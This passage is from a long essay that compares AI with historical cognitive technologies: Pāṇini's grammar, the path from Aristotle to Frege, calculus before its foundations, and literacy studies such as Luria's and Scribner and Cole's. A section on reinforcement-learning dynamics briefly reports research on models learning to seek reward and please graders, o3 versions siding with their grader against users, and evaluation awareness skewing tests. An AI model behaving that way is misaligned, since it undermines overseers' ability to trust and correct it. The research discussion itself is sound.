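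Chinese mathematicians were solving systems of equations about two thousand years ago. One textbook, the *Nine Chapters*, has a problem about the yields of three grades of grain. The solver lays out the numbers in columns and subtracts multiples of one column from another until only one unknown remains. European textbooks later named the method after Gauss.

Logan could reply that these are procedures and that only the Greeks deduced theorems from axioms, and nothing like Euclid's system survives in cuneiform. In 263 CE, however, the Chinese mathematician Liu Hui wrote a commentary on the *Nine Chapters* explaining why its procedures work. The Etruscans used the Greek alphabet, including its vowels, from about 700 BCE, but they left no known deductive geometry, although few long Etruscan texts survive. Greek citizens also argued in public courts and assemblies, which may have contributed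 as much to their interest in proof as the alphabet did.

Logan includes Sanskrit and Arabic scripts among the alphabets, while Havelock accepts only Greek, Roman and Cyrillic. Indian mathematicians developed the place-value numerals that Europeans later adopted, and al-Khwarizmi wrote his book on algebra in Arabic, so this work fits Logan's hypothesis and counts against Havelock's. Logan can also be generous to his own hypothesis when interpreting evidence. He reports that Chinese and North American children both take until about the age of eight to learn to read and write, and concludes that the North Americans must be learning something extra. But the finding is also consistent with the alphabet teaching them nothing extra.

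Grosswiler (2004), in *Dispelling the Alphabet Effect*, argues that writing has an effect common to alphabetic and non-alphabetic cultures. In a passage quoted in *Betting on the Alphabet*, he adds that neither Europe nor China formulated laws of nature as a basis for systematic science before 1600. By then Europeans had used alphabets for over two thousand years, so the alphabet alone can't have been enough to produce such science. Logan himself now divides the history differently. His sequence in *The Evolutionary Chain of Eight Forms of Language* (2023) runs from speech and writing through mathematics, science and computing to AI, and doesn't list the alphabet as a separate form.

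### A grammar that people learned by heart

Fang and colleagues say that alphabetic writing in Greece made it possible to study language and argument. But Babylonian scribes were already studying grammar in the early second millennium BCE, and they wrote in cuneiform, which is not an alphabet. They drew up long tables of Sumerian verb forms with translations into Akkadian, their own language. Pāṇini's grammar of Sanskrit is a more serious challenge to their claim, because it may not have depended on writing at all.

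Pāṇini composed almost four thousand very short rules. One of them, the three-word *iko yaṇ aci*, deals with what happens when two vowels meet. For example, *dadhi* ("curds") followed by *atra* ("here") becomes *dadhy atra*, and *madhu* ("honey") followed by *atra* becomes *madhv atra*.

To understand it, one needs the list of sounds that comes with the grammar. The list begins like this, with capitals for consonants that only mark the end of a group:

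```
a i u Ṇ | ṛ ḷ K | e o Ṅ | ai au C | h y v r Ṭ | l Ṇ
```

A sound followed by a later marker stands for that sound and all the others up to the marker, leaving out any markers in between. So *ik* is i, u, ṛ and ḷ, *ac* is all the vowels, and *yaṇ* is y, v, r and l. Pāṇini uses ordinary Sanskrit case endings in a technical sense. The ending on *iko* means "in place of", the one on *aci* means "before", and the one on *yaṇ* marks the replacement. The rule therefore means that y, v, r and l replace i, u, ṛ and ḷ before a vowel. Another rule matches two lists of equal length item by item, so i becomes y and u becomes v.

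In *dadhi atra*, the final i belongs to *ik* and the next sound belongs to *ac*, so the i turns into y. But *dadhi iha*, which also means "curds here", becomes *dadhīha* with a long vowel, because a narrower rule for two similar vowels overrides this one. A programmer could turn both rules into code with little interpretation. Some of the grammar's other rules can't apply until a speaker decides who is doing what in the sentence, so the grammar isn't fully automatic.

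The sinologist Victor Mair says people passed on Pāṇini's rules orally from the beginning. In the comments below Mair's *The Origin(s) of Writing* (2022), a reader replies that Pāṇini almost certainly knew about writing, through the Persian empire, and chose to keep to the oral tradition. One of Pāṇini's rules covers a word for "scribe", which supports the claim that he knew about writing. The anthropologist Jack Goody suspected that writing had helped in designing the sound list. Nobody knows whether Pāṇini worked out his system in writing before teaching it.

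If Pāṇini composed his grammar entirely in his head, the claim that formal grammar needs writing is false. If he used notes, writing may have helped him invent the system, but his successors could still learn and apply it from memory. Either way, Indian reciters had another method of turning speech into something they could study. They memorised the sacred hymns exactly, both as continuous verse and as a sequence of separate words, and comparing the two versions shows how sounds change where words meet. So grammarians may need only a fixed text, which people can write down or memorise.

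Sanskrit astronomers had a spoken form of place value. They represented digits with the names of things that come in known numbers, and they gave the units first, so "mountains, oceans, fires" could stand for seven, four and three, which makes 347. They also had written numerals, but the verse form was easier to memorise and harder to miscopy.

### From Aristotle to Frege

Aristotle's logic deals with statements that relate two general terms, such as "all Greeks are human". A syllogism joins two such statements through a shared term. If all Greeks are human and all humans are mortal, then all Greeks are mortal. Aristotle replaced the terms with letters, which shows that the argument works for any subject. His formal logic came two thousand years before calculus. Fang and colleagues fit it into their order by dividing logic between two stages, with Aristotle in the third and Leibniz, Frege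 and Russell in the fifth.

Even with that division, the dates overlap. Leibniz was already looking for an alphabet of simple concepts in 1666, about nine years before he worked out his version of calculus. He hoped people would settle disagreements by calculating. In 1679 he tried giving concepts numbers. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "human", meaning rational animal, is their product, 6. In this scheme, "all humans are animals" is true because 6 is divisible by 2. Leibniz needed a more complicated scheme for negative statements, and he never found the complete list of simple concepts that the plan required.

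George Boole got further in 1847 by leaving out the search for simple concepts. He used letters to stand for classes of things and wrote xy for the things that belong to both x and y. "All X are Y" becomes x = xy, because picking out the Ys among the Xs leaves all the Xs. The syllogism about the Greeks then takes one line of algebra. If x = xy and y = yz, replacing y with yz in the first equation gives x = xyz, and since xy = x, this simplifies to x = xz, or "All X are Z".

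Neither syllogisms nor Boole's classes can express why some obviously valid arguments hold. A famous example comes from the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, a contemporary of Boole: all horses are animals, so the head of a horse is the head of an animal. A syllogism would have to treat "head of a horse" and "head of an animal" as two new terms, and the premise doesn't mention either. Boole's classes have the same limitation because they can't represent the relation between a head and its owner.

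Gottlob Frege's notation of 1879 can represent relations and also the words "every" and "some". In modern symbols, with ∀ for "for every", ∃ for "there is", ∧ for "and" and → for "if … then", the argument looks like this:

```
∀x (Horse(x) → Animal(x))

therefore

∀x ( ∃y (Horse(y) ∧ HeadOf(x,y)) → ∃y (Animal(y) ∧ HeadOf(x,y)) )
```

To prove it, suppose something is the head of a horse, b. By the premise, b is an animal, so the thing is the head of an animal. The proof works because "horse" remains a separate term inside "head of a horse", so the premise can apply to it.

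The proposed order has its best support in the step from calculus to formal logic. Boole solved problems in calculus by treating the instruction "differentiate" as a symbol that obeys algebraic rules, and he later took a similar approach to logic. Frege took the idea of a function from mathematics and applied it to sentences, so that "is a horse" behaves like a function that gives "true" or "false". Calculus therefore contributed to modern formal logic, although people could pursue the same goal without it, as Leibniz did in his early plan. It is much harder to find anything that grammar contributed to calculus.

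### AI began with formal logic

AI's chronology is a bigger problem for the recapitulation claim. In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw ran the Logic Theorist, which many historians regard as the first AI program. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from formal logic.

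One of these is the theorem that if a statement implies its own negation, then it is false. In symbols, this is (p → ¬p) → ¬p, where ¬ means "not". The program had an axiom that if "A or A" is true, then A is true. It substituted ¬p for A to get "if ¬p or ¬p, then ¬p". The book defines p → q as "¬p or q", so "¬p or ¬p" can be replaced with p → ¬p, which gives the theorem.

For harder theorems the program worked backwards, looking for a simpler statement from which the theorem would follow and then trying to prove that. There were far too many statements to try them all, so it used rules of thumb to choose among them. By 1960 the logician Hao Wang had a program that proved all the book's theorems of this basic kind, more than 200 of them, in a few minutes of calculation.

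Programs for grammar and calculus also came early. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated Russian sentences using a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. James Slagle's program SAINT (1961) solved 84 of the 86 symbolic integration problems he gave it, many of them from university examinations. Programs that could write fluently on almost any subject came six decades later.

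| | People | Computer programs |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent ordinary language | Speech, tens of thousands of years ago | About 2020 |
| Explicit rules of grammar | Second millennium BCE | 1954 |
| Calculus | 1660s to 1680s | 1961 |
| Symbolic logic | 1847 to 1879 | 1956 |

There are reasons for this order. People learn to speak as small children but find formal logic difficult. Computers follow explicit rules exactly, so programmers could automate logic as soon as they had the machines, but nobody could write down all the rules of ordinary conversation. The machines also depend on logic, because their circuits carry out Boole's "and", "or" and "not", and a transformer runs on those circuits like any other program. AI therefore relied on formal logic, the last invention in the human series, before it reached the first stage of its own series.

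Fang and colleagues might reply that modern AI descends from neural networks, not from programs like the Logic Theorist. The philosopher Sybille Krämer explains in the Goethe-Institut's *Digitalism as a cultural technique* that both approaches go back to the beginning of AI, so the neural line does have a separate history. But it also began with logic. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published the first mathematical model of a neural network in 1943, in a paper they called a "logical calculus". Their simplified neuron fires when enough of its inputs are active. A neuron with two inputs computes "and" if it needs both to be active, and "or" if it needs only one.

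The proposed order also fails if we count only widespread use. Companies were using rule-based expert systems in the 1980s, long before the public had a program that could converse fluently on any subject.

### Ordering the stages by generality

The best defence of the proposed order is to arrange the stages by how general a system's representations are, not by date. The Logic Theorist could only prove theorems in one small part of logic. Its programmers had supplied the axioms and the methods, much as others later supplied MYCIN with medical rules. On this reading it belongs to the cuneiform stage because it was narrow and hand-made, regardless of its subject matter. The transformer could represent almost anything. The final stage would be a system as general as the transformer that does all its reasoning formally, and nobody had that in 1956.

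The defence is partly right, because a program that proves theorems about "or" and "not" is not the provably safe general intelligence that Fang and colleagues expect at the end. But the human inventions don't become steadily more general. Writing is one of the most general, since later cuneiform scribes could write any sentence of their language, as alphabet users can. Calculus is one of the least general, because it deals only with quantities and so covers far less than ordinary language does. Formal logic applies to arguments on any subject, but people can't use it to tell a joke or ask for directions.

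The dates still fit the proposed order poorly if a supporter counts only systems built on the transformer, which was introduced in 2017. In 2020 OpenAI trained a transformer called GPT-f to write formal proofs, some of which were accepted into a public library of computer-checked mathematics. Chain-of-thought prompting, which Fang and colleagues put two stages before formal logic, became widely known in 2022. GPT-f was a specialised model, so general-purpose models may still have become good at written reasoning before formal proof, but that order would cover only one kind of system over less than ten years.

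## Calculus before its foundations, and AI before its theory

Unlike the recapitulation claim, the missing-theory claim doesn't depend on the order of stages. Calculus worked without foundations for about 150 years. AI also lacks a theory, but of a different kind, which limits what we can learn about AI from the history of calculus.

### Newton's small increment

To find the slope of the curve y = x² at some point, Newton let x grow by a tiny increment, which he wrote as o. Then x² grows to

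```
(x + o)² = x² + 2xo + o²
```

so the increase is 2xo + o². Dividing this by o gives 2x + o. Newton then dropped the o, which left 2x. At x = 3, for example, the slope is 6, and arithmetic supports this. An increment of 0.1 gives 6.1, and an increment of 0.001 gives 6.001.

But o can't be zero during the division, because dividing by zero is undefined, and it has to be zero at the end, or 2x + o would not equal 2x. The Irish philosopher and bishop George Berkeley made this objection in *The Analyst* (1734). He complained that mathematicians assumed an increment, derived a result from it, and then dropped the assumption but kept the result. He called the vanished increments "the ghosts of departed quantities". Berkeley was mainly defending religion, since he thought people who reasoned like this had no right to mock the mysteries of faith. He accepted that the answers were right, and suggested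 that two mistakes cancelled out. Treating a short piece of the curve as straight makes the slope too large by o, and the mathematician then discards exactly o.

Augustin-Louis Cauchy based calculus on limits instead, in textbooks of 1821 and 1823, and Karl Weierstrass later stated the definition entirely in inequalities. The slope is the number L if, for every positive margin of error ε, however small, there is a positive distance δ such that the ratio is within ε of L whenever o is closer to zero than δ but isn't zero. For x², the ratio 2x + o differs from 2x by o. Any non-zero o within 0.001 of zero therefore keeps the error below 0.001, and δ can always equal ε. The definition never sets o to zero, so Berkeley's contradiction disappears.

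In the early 1960s the logician Abraham Robinson showed that mathematicians could have kept infinitely small numbers. He used formal logic to construct a number system that contains the ordinary numbers as well as positive numbers smaller than any ordinary positive number. In this system 2x + o is a valid number slightly different from 2x, and the slope is the ordinary number closest to it. Dropping the o is therefore a kind of rounding and doesn't imply that o is zero. The early practice was sounder than Berkeley thought, but the logic needed to show this didn't exist in 1734.

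### What worked and what went wrong

Mathematicians achieved a great deal before Cauchy. In November 1758 Alexis Clairaut, with help from Jérôme Lalande and Nicole-Reine Lepaute, calculated how much Jupiter and Saturn would delay Halley's comet. He predicted that the comet would pass closest to the Sun in mid-April 1759. It did so on 13 March, about a month earlier than he predicted, after a 76-year orbit.

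Some of the reasoning was much riskier than dropping an o. In 1735 Leonhard Euler worked out the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, which had defeated mathematicians for decades. He wrote the same function in two ways:

```
sin x / x = 1 − x²/6 + …
sin x / x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²) …
```

The first line is a standard series. Euler got the second by listing the points where the function is zero and factorising it as if it were an ordinary polynomial. Comparing the x² terms gives 1/6 = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)/π², so the sum is π²/6, or about 1.644934. The factorisation is correct, but Euler had not justified it. The same rule fails for sin x multiplied by eˣ, a different function with the same zeros as sin x. Euler could trust his answer because it agreed with the value he had already calculated to several decimal places by another method.

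The lack of foundations did lead to errors, mostly about unfamiliar functions. In 1806 André-Marie Ampère tried to prove that every continuous curve has a definite slope except at isolated points, and textbooks repeated the result for decades. In 1872 Weierstrass presented a continuous curve so jagged that it has no slope anywhere. Cauchy made a similar mistake in the very textbook that began the repair. He claimed that if infinitely many continuous functions add up to a definite value at every point, then their sum is continuous. In 1826 Niels Henrik Abel pointed to an exception:

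```
sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − …
```

Every term is a smooth wave, but the sum follows the straight line x/2 and then jumps at x = π from nearly π/2 to nearly −π/2.

These series mattered because Joseph Fourier had begun using them in 1807 to describe how heat spreads. So weak foundations did little harm while mathematicians worked with familiar functions and could check their answers, but did more harm when mathematicians extended the methods to new cases.

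### Why calculus got its foundations

Whether AI is likely to get a similar repair depends on why calculus got one. Finding the faulty step was not enough, since Berkeley identified it in 1734 and mathematicians took almost ninety years to replace it. Joseph-Louis Lagrange tried in 1797 to define slopes by algebra alone, using infinite series, but Cauchy found functions for which this didn't work.

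Cauchy succeeded in making calculus more rigorous partly because he could build on existing practice. The historian Judith Grabiner traces his inequalities to eighteenth-century approximation methods, in which mathematicians estimated how large an error could be. Cauchy turned those estimates into definitions. He also had to explain calculus to students at the École polytechnique, and Fourier's series had made the old intuitions less reliable.

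This history gives some support to people who expect AI practice to produce its own theory, but the theory AI lacks is of a different kind. A mathematician in 1750 could predict where a comet would be without being able to justify the steps of the calculation. When someone trains a neural network today, every step is well-defined arithmetic, and Weierstrass would have accepted the slopes it uses, so there is no contradiction to remove like the one Berkeley found in calculus. But nobody can work out in advance everything the finished network will do.

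In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that neural networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because their workings are hidden. Researchers know the rule that changes a network during training and can record every number in it. Simon and colleagues want a "mechanics" of learning, comparable to the mechanics of gases or fluids, and they expect it to predict typical cases accurately rather than give guarantees for the worst ones. Such a theory would be a branch of physics rather than a rigorous foundation like the one Weierstrass gave calculus, so the steam engine, which was developed before thermodynamics, would be a better historical parallel for AI than calculus is.

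### Alchemy and steam engines

The best-known quarrel over the missing theory began in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi, a Google researcher accepting an award for an older paper, told a large conference that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He meant that researchers were collecting tricks without knowing why they worked. One of his examples was an email from an engineer whose network had suddenly stopped learning. Its error rate had gone from under 25% to almost 100% because another team had changed how the software rounded numbers.

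Rahimi also criticised the standard explanation of batch normalisation, a popular technique that rescales the signals inside a network. Its inventors said it worked by keeping the distribution of those signals stable. The following year, researchers at MIT deliberately made the distribution unstable, and networks with batch normalisation still trained well. As with Newton's o, the method worked even though the explanation people gave for it was inadequate.

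Yann LeCun, then Facebook's leading AI researcher, called the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he wrote that devices have "almost always" come before the theory that explains them: the telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He thought theorists naturally choose simple problems and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance. He said that blaming engineers for the lack of theory was like criticising James Watt for not being Carnot, the French engineer who founded the theory of heat engines.

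LeCun's "almost always" is too strong. James Clerk Maxwell's equations predicted radio waves about two decades before Heinrich Hertz produced any, and Turing described a universal computer before anyone had built an electronic one. LeCun had better evidence from his own field. He argued that researchers abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, in favour of methods with better proofs, because neural networks came with no guarantee that training would succeed. He compared this to searching for lost keys under a street light while knowing they are somewhere else.

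The Live Science article *Google AI Expert* reports that Rahimi and several colleagues later proposed removing the parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see which ones matter, and running basic sanity tests on its results. These were modest demands, which engineers can meet without a theory. Rahimi was willing to tolerate alchemy in a photo-sharing service, but thought AI had become too important to society for developers to keep working that way.

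### Aiming a rocket without calculus

Eliezer Yudkowsky used calculus as the missing theory in *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded to study the risks of advanced AI. It is set in a world where people have some experience of rockets but haven't discovered calculus or Newton's laws. Beth, a researcher, explains that a rocket pointed at the Moon probably won't get there, and that "nobody knows how to aim any kind of rocket anywhere". Her colleagues study how fast they would have to fire a cannonball for it to circle the Earth. They hope this simple case will make them less confused about motion in general, though they don't plan to reach the Moon by cannon.

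Aiming the rocket stands for aligning AI, which means getting a system to pursue the goals people intend. Training a model until its answers look good would be like pointing the nose at the Moon. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, an essay that makes the same comparison, argues that aiming a rocket may need theory that getting it off the ground does not. Yudkowsky was writing about aiming, so the objection that AI is more forgiving than rocketry is weak. It rests on the fact that developers can often improve a network by doubling its size, while a rocket with twice the fuel might explode, and this difference concerns only whether the rocket flies.

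In the missing-theory claim, calculus is a practice without a theory, but in the dialogue it is the missing theory itself. Beth could have planned her route with the calculus of 1700, before it had rigorous foundations. Yudkowsky is therefore asking for someone to do for AI what Newton did in developing calculus, rather than what Weierstrass did later in making it rigorous.

*An extended rocket alignment analogy* points out that, besides applying Newton's physics, engineers had to develop fuels, heat-resistant materials, and ways to communicate with a rocket in flight, and that many of these problems were at least as hard as the theory. The Soviet probe Luna 1 missed the Moon by about 6,000 kilometres in January 1959 because of a mistake in timing its engine, even though its designers knew all the relevant physics. Luna 2 hit the Moon that September. Yudkowsky's argument therefore needs the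 further premise that people may not get a second attempt with a sufficiently powerful AI.

### What failure costs and whether anyone notices

A false theorem in 1806 caused mathematicians some embarrassment. Steam engines were more dangerous. More than a thousand people died when the boilers of the Mississippi steamer *Sultana* exploded in 1865. But each explosion was local and obvious, so engineers and governments could respond before the next boiler was built. Most AI failures today are closer to the milder cases. If an AI agent breaks a program, its user can usually restore the old version. An agent that controls a power grid could do far more harm, and the disaster that worries Yudkowsky would leave nobody able to learn from it.

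Early users of calculus relied on outside checks to catch errors. In 1747 Clairaut calculated how quickly the far point of the Moon's orbit moves round the Earth and got about half the observed speed, so he proposed changing Newton's law of gravity. Two years later he found that some terms he had left out as too small to matter were large enough to double the answer. He discovered the mistake because he could compare his result with measurements of the Moon's motion.

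AI researchers have an equally good check when a model writes a program or a formal proof, but a worse one when they want to know what a model is trying to do. Observing the Moon does not change how it moves, but OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of tests of their behaviour.

*Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post by a teacher of cryptography, suggests a closer parallel in that field, comparing the codes and ciphers used before its modern theory to alchemy. People who use a weak cipher may have no sign that anything is wrong, because their messages still arrive. German forces relied on the Enigma machine until the end of the Second World War while the British read many of their messages. When failures can go unnoticed like this, a long record of apparent success is poor evidence of safety.

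Mathematicians also had the advantage of a subject that didn't change. The curve y = x² was the same for Weierstrass as it had been for Newton. AI changes while people study it, and a theory of the language models of 2020 would have left out the reinforcement learning that shaped those of 2026. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) gives this as a reason to put less effort into testing current models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals their developers didn't intend. Such tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do", so the company now studies how changes in training shape behaviour. A theory can still apply to new models if it concerns something that lasts across generations, as the basic training method largely has.

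LeCun's argument is therefore strongest for making AI more capable, where failures are usually visible and researchers can try again. It is much weaker for alignment, where a model's behavior may conceal a failure, or a single failure may leave no chance to try again. Researchers still need experiments to develop theories of complicated systems, but they can't count on theory arriving in time just because it did for steam engines.

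### One result from the new theory

Simon and colleagues are optimistic, but more than eight years after Rahimi's talk they still describe the training and use of large models as "more alchemy than science". However, they can point to results that make exact predictions, including one about the size of the steps in training.

The loss is a number that measures how badly a network is doing. In gradient descent, the basic method of training, a computer calculates the slope of the loss for each adjustable number and moves that number a little way downhill. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. Suppose there is only one adjustable number, w, and the loss is ½sw², where s is the curvature, or how sharply the curve bends. By Newton's rule the slope is sw, so one step changes w to

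```
w − ηsw = (1 − ηs)w
```

With a learning rate of 0.1, the result depends on the curvature like this:

| Curvature s | Each step multiplies w by | Values of w, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 |
| 20 | −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| 25 | −1.5 | 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.375 |

When the curvature is above 2/η, which is 20 here, each step overshoots the bottom of the valley by more than the last. So one would expect training to fail if a network's largest curvature, called its sharpness, rose above this value.

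Jeremy Cohen and colleagues tested this in 2021 by training three network designs to classify small photographs. In each network the sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there, while the loss kept falling overall. They called this the edge of stability. Later work explained why training doesn't break down at this point. The loss of a real network isn't an exact parabola, and when the numbers swing back and forth across a steep valley, the swings also push them towards a place where the valley is less steep. The sharpness drops, the swings die down, and the sharpness begins to rise again.

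Theorists often simplify training by treating its steps as infinitely small, much as Newton dropped his o. Infinitely small steps put no limit on curvature, so this simplification misses the edge of stability. In 2025 Cohen and colleagues restored the effect of step size as a penalty on curvature, and their equations closely predicted the whole course of training in realistic networks. But the method works fully only when each step uses all the training data. Developers normally use a small random batch at each step and more complicated update rules, which the theory doesn't yet fully cover. No one can explain quantitatively why curvature rises during the training of realistic networks.

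Theory has been more useful in choosing the learning rate. The best value usually falls as a network gets wider, and searching for it on a huge model takes a lot of computing power. Theorists studying infinitely wide networks found a way to rescale a network's settings so that the best learning rate stays nearly the same at every width. Developers can then find it on a small model and use it on a large one. Simon and colleagues admit that the mathematics doesn't fully explain why this works so well at the widths people actually use.

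Other regularities in AI still have no established theory behind them, just as Kepler's laws had none until Newton derived them from gravity. A model's loss falls along a predictable curve as developers add data, computing power and parameters, but nobody can reliably calculate from first principles how steep that curve will be.

### Which habits training spreads

Even a complete mechanics of this kind would not tell Beth where her rocket is going. It deals with quantities such as loss and curvature, and Simon and colleagues say it would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Yuchen et al.) found across 13 models that the main changes to a network during reinforcement learning follow nearly a straight line. Extending the line from an early stretch of training made it possible to finish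 up to 2.5 times as fast while keeping more than 96% of the reasoning performance. This method predicts the network's final parameters, but not whether the model will have become more honest.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses that sort of question directly by introducing trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The basic idea resembles natural selection. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts include reasoning about how to please its grader, and these attempts earn a reward 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest. Out of 100 attempts, 42 will be rewarded, and 6 of those will include such reasoning. If training makes the model resemble its rewarded attempts, the share rises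 from 10% to 6 in 42, or about 14%. After ten rounds at the same reward rates, it would be over 86%.

Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. A simpler model in *Physics of RL* suggests why. A model can practise pleasing the grader on every task, but it can practise a specialised trick only on the kind of task the trick is for. The result depends on reward-seeking helping on average and carrying over to new tasks at least as well as specialised tricks do. The essay also assumes that every attempt either seeks reward or doesn't, and that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a model that is also thinking about its grader. It calls such assumptions unrealistic and proposes testing them on small models built for the purpose.

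Researchers may not be measuring the right things. Betley (2026) argues in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* that alignment research probably lacks suitable concepts, and that better ones might correspond more closely to what training selects. Calculus is an encouraging precedent because the concept of a limit removed a difficulty that had lasted for generations. But mathematicians could show that the limit was the right concept by proving theorems with it, while researchers have to judge a concept for describing language models by how well it predicts the models' behavior.

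Early predictions have had mixed results. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that, over a single run of reinforcement learning, successive versions of OpenAI's o3 increasingly sided with their grader against users or developers. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce it. With a mature theory, researchers could have predicted how much training the effect requires and how varied that training must be.

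## Experiments on people who gain writing, number words or AI

Researchers can test the succession claim more directly than the other two, because it concerns what a technology does to the people who use it. In 1991 the psychologists Gavriel Salomon, David Perkins and Tamar Globerson distinguished effects *with* a technology from effects *of* it. Someone who gets 347 × 28 right on paper but would have got it wrong mentally shows an effect with paper. If years of written arithmetic also made that person better at reasoning without paper, that would be an effect of paper. Effects with an invention are enough to make it a cognitive technology. But people who say that writing changed human thought, and that AI will change it again, usually mean effects of the technology, which are much harder to demonstrate.

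### The literacy thesis

In *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963), Jack Goody and the literary historian Ian Watt argued for the literacy thesis, which holds that writing changes how people reason as well as letting them store words. One of their examples comes from Gonja, a kingdom in what is now northern Ghana. Around 1900, people there said that its founder had seven sons, one for each division of the kingdom. Two of the divisions then disappeared, and sixty years later people said he had five sons. Storytellers had kept whatever still explained the present, and nobody in Gonja had an earlier version to compare with the new one. We know about the change only because outsiders had written down the first version. Goody and Watt argued that readers who can compare two written accounts begin to notice contradictions, and that this habit helped the Greeks develop history, scepticism and logic.

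Walter Ong, a Jesuit priest and literary scholar, argued in *Orality and Literacy* (1982) that people who have learned to write think differently even when they are speaking. He also argued that people without writing don't reason in syllogisms or sort things into abstract categories.

Goody and Watt mainly described societies that build up written records over generations, a process nobody can reproduce in an experiment. Ong's claim about individuals, which relied heavily on one set of interviews, is easier to test.

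### Luria's interviews in Uzbekistan

The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria led two expeditions to Central Asia, mostly to Uzbekistan, in 1931 and 1932. The state was opening literacy classes there and forcing farmers into collectives, so he could compare illiterate villagers with neighbours who had recently received some schooling.

In one task, Luria told people that all bears in the snowy far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. One villager replied that he had only ever seen a black bear, and that each place has its own animals. When Luria's team pressed them, villagers said that only someone who had been there could answer. They did better when the premises were about things they knew, such as where cotton grows. Collective-farm workers with a little schooling usually drew the conclusion without trouble.

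Luria also showed people pictures of a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log, and asked which three belonged together. Of 26 illiterate peasants, 21 grouped objects like these by how people use them, insisting, for example, that the log belonged with the saw because a saw is no use without wood. All 12 young people with a year or two of schooling grouped the tools together.

The differences are large, but it isn't clear that they are differences in the ability to reason. The villager who refused to discuss Novaya Zemlya used a valid syllogism to justify his refusal. He believed that only people who have been to a place can speak about it, and he hadn't been there, so he concluded that he couldn't speak about it. But he wouldn't accept a stranger's premise and reason from it, which is something teachers ask children to do every day. Dias, Roazzi and Harris (2005) later found that Brazilian adults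 with little or no schooling reasoned more accurately from unfamiliar premises when they were told that the premises were facts about a distant planet, where nobody could be expected to have any experience.

Luria's design also can't separate the effects of writing from those of the other changes in people's lives. The people who had learned to read had also attended classes, joined collective farms and taken part in planning meetings. The interviews took place during forced collectivisation, when villagers had good reason to be careful about what they said to educated strangers.

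### A script that people learn outside school

Later research also struggled to separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling. In the 1960s the psychologist Patricia Greenfield asked Wolof children in Senegal to sort pictures and objects into groups. Schoolchildren switched more easily between sorting by colour, shape and use, and could explain their choices. Greenfield thought written language encouraged abstract thought, but the children in her study who could read were also the ones who went to school.

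The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied the Vai of north-west Liberia, some of whom had learned to read without going to school. According to Spinuzzi (2018), in *Reading :: The Psychology of Literacy*, Scribner and Cole designed their study with Luria's expedition in mind. The Vai invented a script for their own language in the nineteenth century. Each sign stands for a syllable, and people learn the script from one another, without professional teachers. Between 20% and 25% of Vai men could read and write it, according to Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Literacy without Schooling*. Some Vai had also been to school, and many could not read at all.

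Scribner and Cole first gave more than 700 adults questionnaires and tests, including sorting and reasoning tasks like those earlier researchers had used. People with more years of school did better, but people who could read the Vai script did no better on any of the tests than people who couldn't read.

They then tested a narrower idea, that learning to write makes people better at analysing language, for example at defining words or stating a rule of grammar. Vai readers did slightly better on a few of these tasks, such as explaining what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence. But someone who did well on one task was no more likely to do well on another, so there was no sign of a general skill.

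At this point Scribner and Cole gave up on standard tests and looked at how the Vai use their script. Mostly they write letters, between one and forty a month. A letter has to make sense to somebody far away, and Vai writers by convention tell the reader at the start what the letter is about. So the researchers taught people a simple board game and asked them to explain it, without the board, to someone who had never seen it. Men who could write gave much fuller explanations than men who couldn't, both in conversation and in a dictated letter. They also tended to begin by saying what sort of game it was.

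The second gain came from a defect of the script, which has no spaces between words and doesn't mark tone, though tone can change a word's meaning. Readers sound out strings of syllables with different tones and vowel lengths until they recognise a word. Scribner and Cole therefore played recordings of sentences split into separate syllables, and experienced readers were better than everyone else at putting the sentences back together. They had no advantage when the recordings paused between whole words instead.

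Many Vai also learn to recite the Qur'an. Scribner and Cole reported in their 1981 book that these people did especially well on a memory test in which a list grew by one word at a time, much as a pupil builds up a passage for recitation.

These results are strong evidence against Ong's version of the literacy thesis. Writing did change people's abilities, including when they weren't writing, but only in tasks close to what they had practised. Even in those tasks, some people who couldn't read scored as high as those who could. People weren't randomly assigned to learn the script, so the letter writers may have been better at explaining things before they learned it. This makes the narrow gains less certain, but it gives Ong's version little support, since we would expect abler people to do better on the general tests too.

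The Vai findings are weaker evidence against Goody and Watt's version. The Vai used their script for letters, accounts, lists of funeral gifts and a few family histories. They had no libraries, and anyone could learn by word of mouth nearly everything that was written down. Studying them therefore could not test the idea that writing matters because a society can accumulate and compare texts over centuries. Scribner and Cole themselves suggested that people who use writing for many different purposes might develop more general skills.

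### Brain scans of late readers

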